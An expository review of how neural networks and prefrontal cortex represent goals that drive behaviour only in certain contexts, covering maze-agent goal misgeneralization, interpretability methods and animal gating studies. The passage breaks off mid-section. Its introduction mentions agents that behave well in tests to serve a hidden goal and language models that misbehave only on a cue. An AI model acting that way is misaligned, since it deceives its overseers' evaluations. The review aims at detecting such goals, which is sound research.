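# Locating context-gated goal representations inside neural networks

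## Goals, contexts and gates in a neural network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a neural network that steers an agent through mazes. In some mazes the agent goes to a piece of cheese, but in others it heads instead for the top-right corner, the area where the cheese always was during training.

A network like this has, in some sense, two goals, and something about the maze determines which of them drives the next move. A context-gated goal representation is activity inside a network that specifies what the network pursues and that drives behaviour only in certain situations. Two fields study such representations. Neuroscientists record from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while a monkey follows one rule or another according to a cue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries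 to explain what a network does by its internal components and computations, study artificial networks, where they can read and overwrite any internal value. The open questions are where the goal is represented, what selects it, and whether an experimenter can remove or replace it without damaging the rest of the network.

These questions matter because a goal that is inactive during testing may become active in use. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagined an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so no test in those mazes can distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to the wrong thing. More varied tests help only if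 they include the context that matters. An agent with a bad goal might also behave well in tests because good behaviour serves that goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to purely behavioural testing in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Examining a network's internals does not by itself solve the problem. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that when the test data fail to elicit a behaviour, the components behind it stay inactive, so a search for unusually active components will miss them. Some language models misbehave only when a particular cue appears, and researchers hope to find the goal or its gate in these models before the cue appears.

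### Terms and methods

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action, or the network that computes the rule. Arghal and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The maze network is a policy that takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. An activation is a number that one unit of a network produces while processing one input, unlike a weight, which stays fixed once training ends. In the maze network, one activation may be high when the cheese is in a particular part of the maze and low when it is elsewhere.

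Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a residual stream, a list of numbers that passes through all the layers, each of which adds to it. If x is the stream's state on entering a layer, the layer computes x′ = x + attention(x) and then outputs x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′), leaving aside a rescaling step. Because each step only adds, the state at any depth is the sum of the starting values and everything earlier components added, so a researcher can examine what each component contributed. For example, at the end of "The capital of France is", the stream may come to carry the information that the next word is "Paris".

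An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. *MURANO* (2026) describes heads as reading from the stream and writing their outputs back to it. One part of the head determines how much each token draws on each earlier one, and another determines what the head copies. When a model processes "Mary was tired, so she", a head can bring information about Mary to the position of "she".

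Single neurons and heads mostly do more than one job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions in a network's activity that carries one kind of information, and the smallest is a single direction. For example, suppose two neurons have activations t + k and t − k, where t encodes the task and k the colour of a stimulus. Each neuron responds to both task and colour, but half their sum gives t and half their difference gives k. Task and colour therefore occupy separate directions in the activity of the same two neurons.

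A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a variable from activations, such as the location of the goal square in a grid. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Zhang and colleagues stress that the network may not use it. Patching, which Mini and colleagues call resampling, tests whether the network uses the information by inserting activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might insert activations from a maze with the cheese on the left into a run with the cheese on the right, to see whether the agent now turns left. The effect is F(õ) − F(o), where F is some measure of the output, o is the original activation and õ is the replacement.

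Ablation disables a component, often by setting its output to zero or to its average. For example, a researcher might disable one attention head and check whether the model can still translate. A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. An activation z becomes z + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on one set of prompts and subtract the average on an opposite set. For example, subtracting the average for sad texts from the average for happy texts may give a vector that makes the model's writing more cheerful.

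### What "goal" can mean

In one sense, a goal is a description that predicts behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for the objective that an ideal observer would infer from everything a system does. Nearly anything has a goal in this sense. A bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, although describing it this way is not useful.

In the other sense, a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues' version, the "mesa-objective", is demanding because it requires the network to search over possible outputs or plans. The mesa-objective is the standard the search uses to rank them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a similarly demanding definition, in which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead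 to outcomes the policy favours.

Looking for a goal inside a maze agent requires less than that. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. *Use and usability* (2026) uses "representation" broadly, to mean an internal state that has content or stands in for something else. Together, these suggest a workable standard for identifying a goal representation in a network's activity. The activity should stand for what the agent pursues, and changing it should competently redirect the agent's behaviour. Probes give evidence about the first condition and patching about the second, and neither condition requires the network to plan ahead.

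Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either sense supports an objective measurement. Behaviour leaves the goal underspecified. A mouse that runs to cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and in a maze with no cheese, random wandering is as consistent with seeking cheese as any other path. Internal states are also problematic, because two networks can pursue the same target by unrelated mechanisms. And a mouse can learn to find cheese while tracking only something yellow, so part of what makes cheese the goal lies outside the mouse's head.

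These are good objections to a universal goal detector, a probe that would read any network's goal from its internals. They apply less to the narrower question of whether this particular activity in one network determines where the agent goes. An experimenter can answer that by changing the activity. The problem of the yellow cheese remains, because moving the signal shows that the agent follows it, but not whether "cheese" is the right name for it.

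### Four parts to look for

A compact way to write a policy that switches goals by context is

a = π(s, g(c))

where a is the action, s the observation, c the context and g(c) the goal that the context selects. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a close relative of this formula, a policy that maps a history and a goal to an action. There the goal is an input. In a context-gated network the selection happens inside.

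The context signal, c, is the activity that represents which situation or rule is in force. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) makes this variable explicit in a learner that infers from its observations whether the present context is familiar or new, and either refines an existing behaviour or adds one to its repertoire. The gate, or selector, is the mechanism by which the context signal determines which goal or evidence drives behaviour, and it corresponds to the function g. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) describes a small example in which a network must respond to one stimulus but not another, and a cue reverses the rule. Each contextual input in effect switches off the association that does not apply.

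The gate delivers the goal content, g(c), which is the activity that specifies what the agent pursues, such as the location of the cheese. The remaining part is the shared machinery, π, which carries out behaviour whichever goal is active. For example, the agent has to get round walls whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) reports a suggestive case in a simulated rat that performed several tasks. Activity in the network's "policy" layers overlapped between some tasks, while activity in its "core" layers stayed largely distinct.

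Any rule that depends on s and c fits the formula trivially if g passes c along unchanged. The formula is informative only if an experimenter can set g(c) to another goal while s stays the same, and π then pursues the new goal competently, even in situations that training never paired with that goal. The maze agent complicates this because it receives no separate context label. The maze is both the observation and the context, so the network must compute c from s.

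g also doesn't have to select only one goal. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described a reading of the maze results in which the agent has several drives and the most active one determines what it does.

### Three accounts of the same behaviour

On the separate-modules account, each goal has its own components and the gate switches between them. The goals are then modular, meaning that an experimenter can remove or swap one goal's components without disrupting the other goals or the shared components. The standard evidence is a double dissociation, in which damaging one set of components impairs goal A but spares goal B, and damaging another set does the reverse.

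Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish several levels at which such a separation can hold. The sets may be different neurons. They may instead be different subspaces, visible only after rotating the activity, as with t and k above, or after applying a more general linear transformation, whose directions need not be at right angles.

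Even if a network keeps its goals in separate modules, it may not use the same weights for a skill that both goals need. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that ordinary networks tended to use different weights for different functions, but also different weights for the same function when it had to run on two separate sets of inputs and outputs. A network with two goals might likewise hold two copies of its navigation skill.

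In the reconfiguration account, the same components serve every goal, and the context signal changes how they respond or interact. Ablating a component would then tend to hurt performance on both goals, while patching the context signal could still switch the network from one goal to the other. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) reviews models of a task in which a cue determines which feature of a stimulus is relevant. Depending on the details of training, a network may solve the task with specialised populations of neurons or with mixed ones, so successful switching is not evidence for either arrangement. Saha and colleagues find that networks whose individual neurons look thoroughly mixed can still be separated into subspaces, which makes the two arrangements harder to distinguish. A finding of mixed neurons therefore supports reconfiguration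 only weakly until someone has also looked for separable subspaces and failed to find them.

On the habit account, the network has a stock of responses tied to situations and no separable goal. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) uses psychology's distinction between goal-directed actions, which an agent takes for the outcome it expects, and habitual actions, which a cue triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. In the classic test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, then eats its fill so that the food loses its value, and the experimenter watches whether it keeps pressing. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that the result depends partly on the amount of training. The rat presses less after moderate training but keeps pressing after extensive training.

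*EVOKE* (2026) applies a related test to language-model agents. It pairs the same situation with two different goals. No action is useful for both, so an agent that responds only to the situation must get at least one wrong. Before the paper's proposed additional training, the agent chose correctly for both goals in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. In more than half of its errors, it took the action that suited the other goal.

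Rajcic and Søgaard cite work in which mice represent their progress through a task, and argue that an animal or a network can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. This could explain the maze agent's trips to the corner, since an agent that moves up and right whenever it can will often end up there without representing a corner. In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought it highly likely that trained networks contain mechanisms such as "I just like going right" alongside other goals. The three accounts can therefore all apply to the same network, which might have a separable goal for the cheese and only a habit that takes it to the corner.

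## How prefrontal circuits choose which evidence counts

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed that the prefrontal cortex holds a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means to achieve it. In their theory, many pathways outside the prefrontal cortex link stimuli to responses. These pathways compete, and the best-established one tends to win. The prefrontal activity provides bias signals that strengthen the pathway suited to the current task, so that it can win even when it is less established.

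Their example is a pedestrian who has always looked left before crossing and is now in England, where the nearest cars come from the right. The street corner alone triggers the habit of looking left. Other cues activate a prefrontal representation of being in England, which favours the pathway for looking right. If that activity fades, the pedestrian looks left again. With enough repetition, the new pathway can work without the prefrontal cortex, and looking right becomes a habit too, like lever-pressing in the extensively trained rats.

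Some of the evidence for the theory comes from people with brain damage. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in. When the word GREEN is printed in red, the habit of reading competes with the instruction, and patients with frontal damage struggle, especially if the instructions change often. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, people sort cards by shape, colour or number, and the rule changes from time to time. People with prefrontal damage learn the first rule without much difficulty but don't adapt when it changes. They can still sort cards, so the damage seems to affect the gate more than the shared machinery.

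In Miller and Cohen's theory, the bias can act on sensory areas, motor areas or the stages between them. The theory is therefore compatible with both early suppression, which weakens irrelevant evidence before it reaches the decision stage, and late selection, in which all the evidence reaches the decision stage but only the relevant part influences the choice.

### The colour-or-motion task

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, tested whether early suppression could explain how monkeys ignore irrelevant evidence. They trained two macaques, A and F, to watch moving coloured dots for 0.75 seconds and then look at one of two targets. The shape and colour of the fixation point signalled the context. The monkey earned a reward for choosing the target on the side towards which most dots moved in the motion context,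 or the target that matched the most common dot colour in the colour context. The same dots could therefore require opposite eye movements in the two contexts. The strength of the motion and colour varied at random, and both monkeys learned to follow the relevant feature and largely ignore the other.

The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to select eye movements. They combined 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons, mostly recorded in separate sessions, into one population. Individual neurons typically mixed signals about choice, context, motion and colour, but each variable had its own direction across the population, much as sums and differences separated task from colour in the earlier two-neuron example.

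As a monkey gathered evidence, activity drifted along the choice direction towards one target or the other. This direction was almost the same in both contexts, so the two tasks seem to share a subspace for accumulating evidence. Motion and colour each pushed activity along its own direction, even when that feature was irrelevant. In monkey A, strong motion in the colour context produced a larger deflection than moderate motion in the motion context. Yet the strong, irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the moderate, relevant motion had a large effect.

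This is hard to explain by early suppression. If the brain ignored motion by weakening the motion signal before it reached the frontal eye field, the signal's size there should have matched its influence on choice. Firing rates in monkey A's middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, also did not change consistently with context.

For colour in monkey F, however, Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early suppression. The colour signal closely resembled the choice signal, as early suppression predicts, but it also appeared weakly along a separate direction in both contexts. Aoi, Mante and Pillow later analysed the recordings with a new method in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (2020) and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

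### How a network can ignore evidence it still carries

To see how late selection might work, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back onto one another so that its activity evolves over time. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs and a context signal. It had to output +1 or −1 according to the relevant feature, and they placed few constraints on how it did so. Its activity reproduced the main features of the monkey recordings, but the sensory signals faded during viewing only in the monkeys.

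The researchers then analysed the network's mechanism. With no sensory input, the network could rest at many points arranged roughly along a line, which they call a line attractor. Its position on the line stores the evidence accumulated so far. A pulse of evidence knocks the activity off the line, and the recurrent connections pull it back, but not necessarily to where it started. The net movement along the line is

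s · i

where i is the input vector, the change in activity that the pulse causes, and s is the selection vector, a direction that depends on the recurrent connections. The dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results.

The formula comes from a linear approximation near a resting point, where activity r changes at the rate dr/dt = Mr and M is a matrix. In suitable coordinates, each component evolves independently as e(t) = e(0)exp(λt). The component that measures position on the line has λ = 0, so it keeps its value. The others decay because their λ has a negative real part. After they decay, all that remains of the pulse is its contribution to the lasting component, which is s · i.

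For example, suppose activity has two coordinates and the line attractor runs along the first. A pulse of motion evidence changes the activity by i = (0.5, −0.5). If s = (1, 1) in the colour context, then s · i = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the activity returns to its starting point. If s = (1, −1) in the motion context, then s · i = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the activity settles one unit further along the line. The pulse initially moves the activity 0.5 units along the line in both contexts, but the recurrent connections then cancel that movement in the colour context and double it in the motion context.

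In the trained network, the context signal changes the selection vector so that it aligns with the relevant input and is at right angles to the irrelevant one. The network therefore gates evidence by changing how it responds as a whole, as in the reconfiguration account, and no component has to block the irrelevant evidence.

### The same choices by two mechanisms

Suppose that the motion evidence is +0.4, favouring the right-hand target, and the colour evidence is −0.8, favouring the left. A simple suppression network has one unit for each feature. The unit's activity is

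max(0, 1 + evidence − 2 if the feature is irrelevant)

and the network's output is the sum of the two units minus 1.

| Context | Motion unit | Colour unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | max(0, 1.4) = 1.4 | max(0, −1.8) = 0 | +0.4 |
| Colour | max(0, −0.6) = 0 | max(0, 0.2) = 0.2 | −0.8 |

A late-selection network can instead hold both values (0.4, −0.8) in both contexts and read only the relevant value. Its selection vector is (1, 0) in the motion context and (0, 1) in the colour context, so its outputs are also +0.4 and −0.8.

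As long as the evidence stays between −1 and +1, the two networks make the same choices, but their internal activity differs. In the motion context, the suppression network's colour unit is at 0 whether the colour evidence is −0.8 or +0.8, so no probe can recover the colour evidence. The late-selection network still holds the colour value, which a probe can read.

Real suppression may be partial. If the inhibition in the example were 1 instead of 2, colour evidence of +0.8 would leave the colour unit at 0.8 in the motion context and raise the output from +0.4 to +1.2. Colour evidence of −0.8 would still leave the output at +0.4. Weakening the inhibition therefore lets colour affect a choice that should depend only on motion, and the same manipulation could be used to test for suppression in a larger network.

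### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, carried out a test of this kind. They argue that earlier analyses missed suppression because they looked for activity that correlates with motion or colour without modelling how these signals interact to produce a choice. Their alternative is to fit a small "latent circuit" to the activity of a large network. The circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Its activity x follows

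dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

where u is the task input, w_rec and w_in contain the strengths of the connections, and f replaces negative values with zero. The model approximates the large network's activity as y = Qx, where the matrix Q spreads each node's activity across many units. The small circuit must also perform the task.

Langdon and Engel first trained a recurrent network of 50 units on the colour-or-motion task. A circuit fitted to the network's activity explained 96% of the variance on test data. In its main connections, each sensory node excited the corresponding choice node, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. This is early suppression, even within one recurrent network, because the inhibition acts on evidence before it reaches the choice nodes.

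The researchers changed the large network's connections to test whether it uses this mechanism, because a close fit does not prove that it does. The matrix Q converts a change in one connection of the small circuit into a pattern of changes across the large network. When they applied the pattern for weaker inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, colour began to influence the large network's choices in the motion context, as the small circuit predicted. When they applied the pattern for a weaker connection from the red node to the right-choice node, the network made fewer rightward choices in the colour context, also as predicted.

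Repeating the fitting with 200 networks trained from different starting weights produced three clusters of circuits. Two of the clusters treated the features or choices asymmetrically, but the circuits in all three suppressed irrelevant evidence.

The earlier caution about probes applies here too. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read motion from the network's activity, and it found a strong motion signal even in the colour context, where motion is irrelevant. Pushing the activity along the decoder's direction barely changed the network's choices, while an equally strong push along the latent circuit's motion direction shifted them in the motion context. Finding the irrelevant colour in the two-unit example would rule out suppression, but a larger network can suppress irrelevant evidence where it would affect choices and still contain a readable copy elsewhere.

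Langdon and Engel then fitted their latent circuit model to Mante and colleagues' recordings and found significant suppression of irrelevant motion and colour in both monkeys. When they removed the connections among the model's nodes, making it more like the earlier analyses, the fitted activity showed less suppression. The same recordings therefore contain both suppressed and largely unsuppressed versions of the evidence, and the disagreement is about which version the monkeys use. The latent circuit's subspace accounted for only 11% of the total variance in monkey A's neural responses and 7% in monkey F's.

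Langdon and Engel could not change connections in the monkeys' brains, so they examined the monkeys' mistakes on trials in which motion and colour favoured different targets. If suppression normally keeps the irrelevant feature from influencing the choice, it should be weaker when the monkey chooses wrongly. They found this in both monkeys and both contexts. The result makes it more plausible that the suppressed signals matter for behaviour, but it is correlational. A lapse of attention, for instance, might weaken the suppression and separately cause the mistake.

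### Gating in the auditory cortex

Evidence can also lose its influence on the way out of a sensory area. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from rats that heard a high or low pitch together with noise from the left or right. Depending on the context, the rat had to use either the pitch or the noise's location to decide whether to lick at a port or hold back.

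The primary auditory cortex carried both features of the sound in both contexts. When a feature was relevant and called for a lick, it also produced activity along an additional "selection" direction. The medial prefrontal cortex carried only the relevant feature. The auditory cortex thus seemed to make only the relevant feature available to the decision.

Barbosa and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find a possible mechanism. In the network, the context signal changed how strongly groups of units responded to further input (their gain). When a group was already highly active before the sound, additional input had little effect on it. If the brain uses the same mechanism, the neurons that pass on location information should be less active before the sound in the location context, and likewise for pitch.

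Before the sound, 48 of 130 neurons in the auditory cortex were less active in the location context, 36 were less active in the pitch context, and 46 showed no significant difference. As predicted, the first group collectively passed on the relevant response in the location context, and the second group did so in the pitch context. Both groups showed this dependence on context more strongly than randomly chosen groups of neurons.

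The researchers also built a two-area model in which the prefrontal cortex stores the context and sends it to the auditory cortex. They describe it as an explicit implementation of Miller and Cohen's theory. They set the connections between the areas by hand, so the model shows that prefrontal feedback could control the gate but not whether it does in rats. They note that the thalamus or amygdala might carry the control signal instead.

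### The dispute over how to code the responses

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that the size of a network's starting weights can determine whether it suppresses irrelevant information. Their networks judged either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on the context. Networks with large starting weights learned up to ten times faster and kept both positions in their internal activity, while those with small starting weights compressed the irrelevant position and handled noisy inputs better.

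In the same study, 32 people learned to judge pictures of trees by either leaf density or branch density. In brain scans, prefrontal and parietal activity matched that of the networks that had started with small weights. It represented each relevant feature along its own direction and the irrelevant feature much more weakly. A decoder could still read the irrelevant feature from early visual cortex.

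Flesch and colleagues also reported compression when they reanalysed the monkey recordings from the colour-or-motion task, which conflicted with the original finding. Part of the confusion came from swapped labels for colour and motion, which they corrected in December 2022. A larger problem was how they had coded the monkeys' responses. Both sides explained this problem in a short joint note, *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023).

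The 2022 analysis coded the evidence by its appearance, as leftward or rightward motion and as red or green, whereas Mante and colleagues had coded it by the eye movement it favoured. The two codes differ for colour because the red and green targets switched sides at random, so red dots could favour an eye movement in either direction. They agree for motion because rightward motion always favoured the right-hand target.

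Many neurons in the frontal eye field respond strongly to the coming eye movement. When motion was relevant, rightward motion usually led to a rightward eye movement, and the activity for that movement inflated the measured motion signal. When motion was irrelevant, it no longer predicted the movement, so the measured signal lost this extra activity and looked weaker, even if the incoming evidence had not changed. Simulations of late selection reproduced this misleading pattern. The original analysis had avoided it by measuring the sensory signals at right angles to the response signal.

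The joint note concludes that the monkey data are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs. The human result does not have the same problem, because the experiment balanced the features against the buttons people pressed. The later latent-circuit analysis also used the monkey recordings, but Langdon and Engel checked for correlations with choice and report that the correlations do not explain the suppression they found.

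### A changed input or a changed selection vector

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, put both kinds of mechanism into one equation. A network that follows the relevant feature needs s · i to be larger when that feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference is

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ means the value in the relevant context minus the value in the irrelevant one, and a bar means the average over the two contexts. The first term captures changes in the input vector and the second captures changes in the selection vector.

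In the worked example, adding one unit of colour evidence to the late-selection network gives an input vector of (0, 1) in both contexts, so Δi is zero. The selection vector changes from (1, 0) when colour is irrelevant to (0, 1) when it is relevant. This gives Δs = (−1, 1) and Δs · ī = 1, so the entire context effect comes from Δs. In the suppression network, the output always adds the two units, so the selection vector is (1, 1) in both contexts. The same evidence gives an input vector of (0, 1) when colour is relevant and (0, 0) when it is irrelevant, so s̄ · Δi = 1 and the entire context effect comes from Δi.

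Pagan and colleagues further divide changes in the input vector into two types. *Direct* input modulation changes the part of the input that lies along the line attractor, so relevant and irrelevant evidence immediately move the choice activity by different amounts. *Indirect* input modulation changes the part at right angles to the line, which affects choice only gradually, as the recurrent connections pull the activity back to the line. A change in the selection vector also acts gradually. Any mixture of the three can solve the task, as long as the line attractor points in the same direction in both contexts.

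Under this framework, finding irrelevant evidence in the monkeys' frontal cortex counts against a gate that blocks it completely, but smaller changes in the input could still produce the context effect. Pagan and colleagues built networks with many different mixtures of mechanisms, and all of them produced average activity similar to that of the animals. When they trained 1,000 networks in the usual way, most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector. The mechanism that training usually produces in artificial networks therefore need not be the one that a brain uses.

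Pagan and colleagues looked for differences between individual animals by training rats to judge trains of short sound pulses by location or by frequency. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more pulses. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. They recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal regions in seven rats. Silencing one of the regions, the frontal orienting fields, in three other rats showed that accurate performance depends on it. Neurons in this region carried irrelevant as well as relevant evidence, unlike those Barbosa and colleagues recorded in the medial prefrontal cortex. Pagan and colleagues also recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex in two rats and found no systematic difference between the regions, so the two studies may disagree more because of their tasks or animals than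 because of the brain area they recorded.

Because the pulses arrived at known moments, the researchers could measure how each one moved activity along the choice direction. The difference between the effects of relevant and irrelevant pulses appeared almost immediately in some cases and grew slowly in others. This timing varied among rats that all performed well, and also within a single rat, which might select location evidence quickly and frequency evidence slowly.

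The timing should affect behaviour too. If the context effect takes time to develop, a pulse just before the decision should influence the choice by a similar amount whether or not the pulse is relevant. If the effect is immediate, even a late pulse should have much more influence when it is relevant. The researchers compared a measure of this timing in the neural activity with one in the rats' choices, using pulses from different halves of the trial. The theory predicted a negative correlation between the two measures, and across rats and features it was −0.73. This is good evidence that the differences between animals were not just noise in the recordings, although it comes from only seven rats, with two features each.

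The experiment cannot separate indirect input modulation from a changing selection vector, because both act gradually. It therefore leaves the location of the gate open. If the selection vector changes, the gate is in the recurrent dynamics of the decision area, but if the input changes, the gate could be in sensory areas or in the pathways from there to the decision area.

The description of a network can depend on the method, even when the network is fully observable. Langdon and Engel also found a context-dependent selection vector in their suppression networks, and they regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues chose coordinates that hid any changes in their network's input vector. When Pagan and colleagues used firing rates instead, they could measure such changes, although trained networks still relied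 mostly on changes in the selection vector.

For the monkeys, the choice between these explanations remains open. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two models to prefrontal recordings, one in which the recurrent dynamics change with context and one in which the inputs change subtly instead. The two models explained the recordings equally well.

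## How the brain reuses the same circuits for several tasks

In the colour-or-motion task, a cue on every trial signalled which feature mattered. Animals often have no such cue and must infer the current rule from their successes and mistakes, then remember it from one trial to the next. An animal that knows several tasks could keep a separate circuit for each or assemble the tasks from shared parts. The difference matters for modularity because damage to a shared part harms every task that uses it.

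### Three tasks with parts in common

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two macaques on three overlapping tasks. On each trial, a monkey saw an object whose colour lay between red and green and whose shape lay between a "bunny" and a "tee". The monkey reported the object's category by looking at one of four targets.

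| Task | Relevant feature | Correct eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

C1 combines the colour judgement from C2 with the pair of targets from S1. The monkeys did one task per block, and the task changed without a cue once their accuracy reached 70%. The pair of targets always changed too, so C2 followed every block of S1 or C1. The monkeys recognised C2 quickly and were 85% correct by trial 15. When C2 ended, they could work out which targets to use but not whether shape or colour mattered. At trial 15 they were correct on 47% of S1 trials and 62% of C1 trials. By trial 75 these figures rose to 71% and 77%.

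The researchers recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 149 in the frontal eye field, 64 in the parietal cortex, 239 in the anterior inferior temporal cortex (a visual area) and 149 in the striatum (part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain). In all five regions, individual neurons responded to mixtures of task variables.

To test whether the tasks share subspaces, Tafazoli and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish red from green in C2 and tested it in C1. It worked in the lateral prefrontal cortex, as did a probe trained in C1 and tested in C2. The researchers conclude that the probe was detecting colour, because red called for different eye movements in the two tasks. Both movements went to the right, so the probe could in principle have been detecting horizontal direction, but the timing makes this unlikely. The shared colour signal appeared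 65 to 84 milliseconds after the object did, while the probe for eye movements, which worked across S1 and C1, picked up a signal only after 128 milliseconds. The researchers ran further controls for movement.

The representation of colour was mostly task-specific outside the lateral prefrontal cortex. Probes could read colour in the other four regions, but in three of them a probe trained on one task worked less well on the other and began to work later. In the fourth, the striatum, such a probe did not work on the other task at all. The tasks did share a representation of eye movement direction in all five regions.

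On C1 trials, the strength of the shared colour signal predicted the later signal for an eye movement between the C1 targets, but not between the C2 targets. On C2 trials, the pattern reversed. A gate that routes one colour signal to different movements would produce this pattern. However, the researchers did not alter either signal, so the correlation does not establish that the colour signal causes the movement signal.

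### A belief about the task

A simplified model of the three tasks needs only three weights. Let colour be +1 for red and −1 for green, and let shape be +1 for a tee and −1 for a bunny. The signals for the two pairs of targets are

S1 and C1 targets: w₁ · colour + w₂ · shape

C2 targets: w₃ · colour

where a positive signal favours the right-hand target of the pair. Setting w₁ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives C1, and doing the same with w₂ or w₃ gives S1 or C2.

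The weights can also take intermediate values while the monkey is unsure. Suppose the task is C1 but the monkey still leans towards S1, with w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6. A red bunny produces 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the monkey wrongly looks to the upper left. When the weights reach 0.6 and 0.4, the signal is +0.2 and the monkey chooses correctly. The monkey responds correctly to a red tee with either set of weights, so it can learn only from objects on which the two rules disagree.

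Tafazoli and colleagues looked for such a shift in the recordings. They trained a probe to distinguish S1 from C1 using lateral prefrontal activity from before the object appeared. The training data came only from the last 75 trials of each block, when the monkeys were performing well. They then applied the probe to earlier trials in C1 blocks. When the last task with these targets had been S1, the probe classified 42% of trials as C1 around trial 40 and 54% around trial 110. When the last such task had been C1, the probe already classified 67% as C1 around trial 40, and the monkeys' accuracy over the first 20 trials was about 10 percentage points higher than after S1.

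The probe could identify the earlier task with 62% accuracy even during the intervening C2 block. The monkeys therefore kept a trace of one rule while following another, which gives some reason to hope that an inactive goal can be found inside a network.

As the signal for C1 grew, the shared colour representation grew stronger and the shape representation faded. The colour probe's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, and the shape probe's fell from 53% to 49%. These changes are small, with chance at 50%, and the probes used neurons pooled from separate recording sessions. The pattern is still informative because several measures moved together. The logarithm of the ratio between how well activity separated the colours and how well it separated the shapes also rose with the signal for C1.

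The signal for the irrelevant feature was weaker in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the frontal eye field and the parietal cortex, but not in the temporal visual area. This looks more like early suppression than like the largely undiminished signals Mante and colleagues reported. After a switch, the monkeys suppressed the unused pair of targets within three to six trials, while the signal for the irrelevant feature faded slowly. Their brains seem to have updated the two parts of the task separately, each as fast as the evidence allowed.

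### Reusable computations in artificial networks

The monkey recordings do not show whether damage to the shared colour subspace would impair both colour tasks. Researchers can test directly for this kind of effect in an artificial network.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks. The context signal was a rule input, a list of 15 numbers with a 1 for the current task and 0 elsewhere. Two of the tasks required the network to remember a direction and respond later, in the same direction for MemoryPro and in the opposite direction for MemoryAnti.

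The networks reused dynamical motifs, the researchers' term for patterns in how activity changes over time that carry out a particular computation. One motif was a ring attractor, a ring of resting states with one for each direction. It stores a direction much as the line attractor in the colour-or-motion network stored accumulated evidence. Several tasks that involved remembering a direction used the same ring.

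To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the rule input from one task's to the other's:

u(α) = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B

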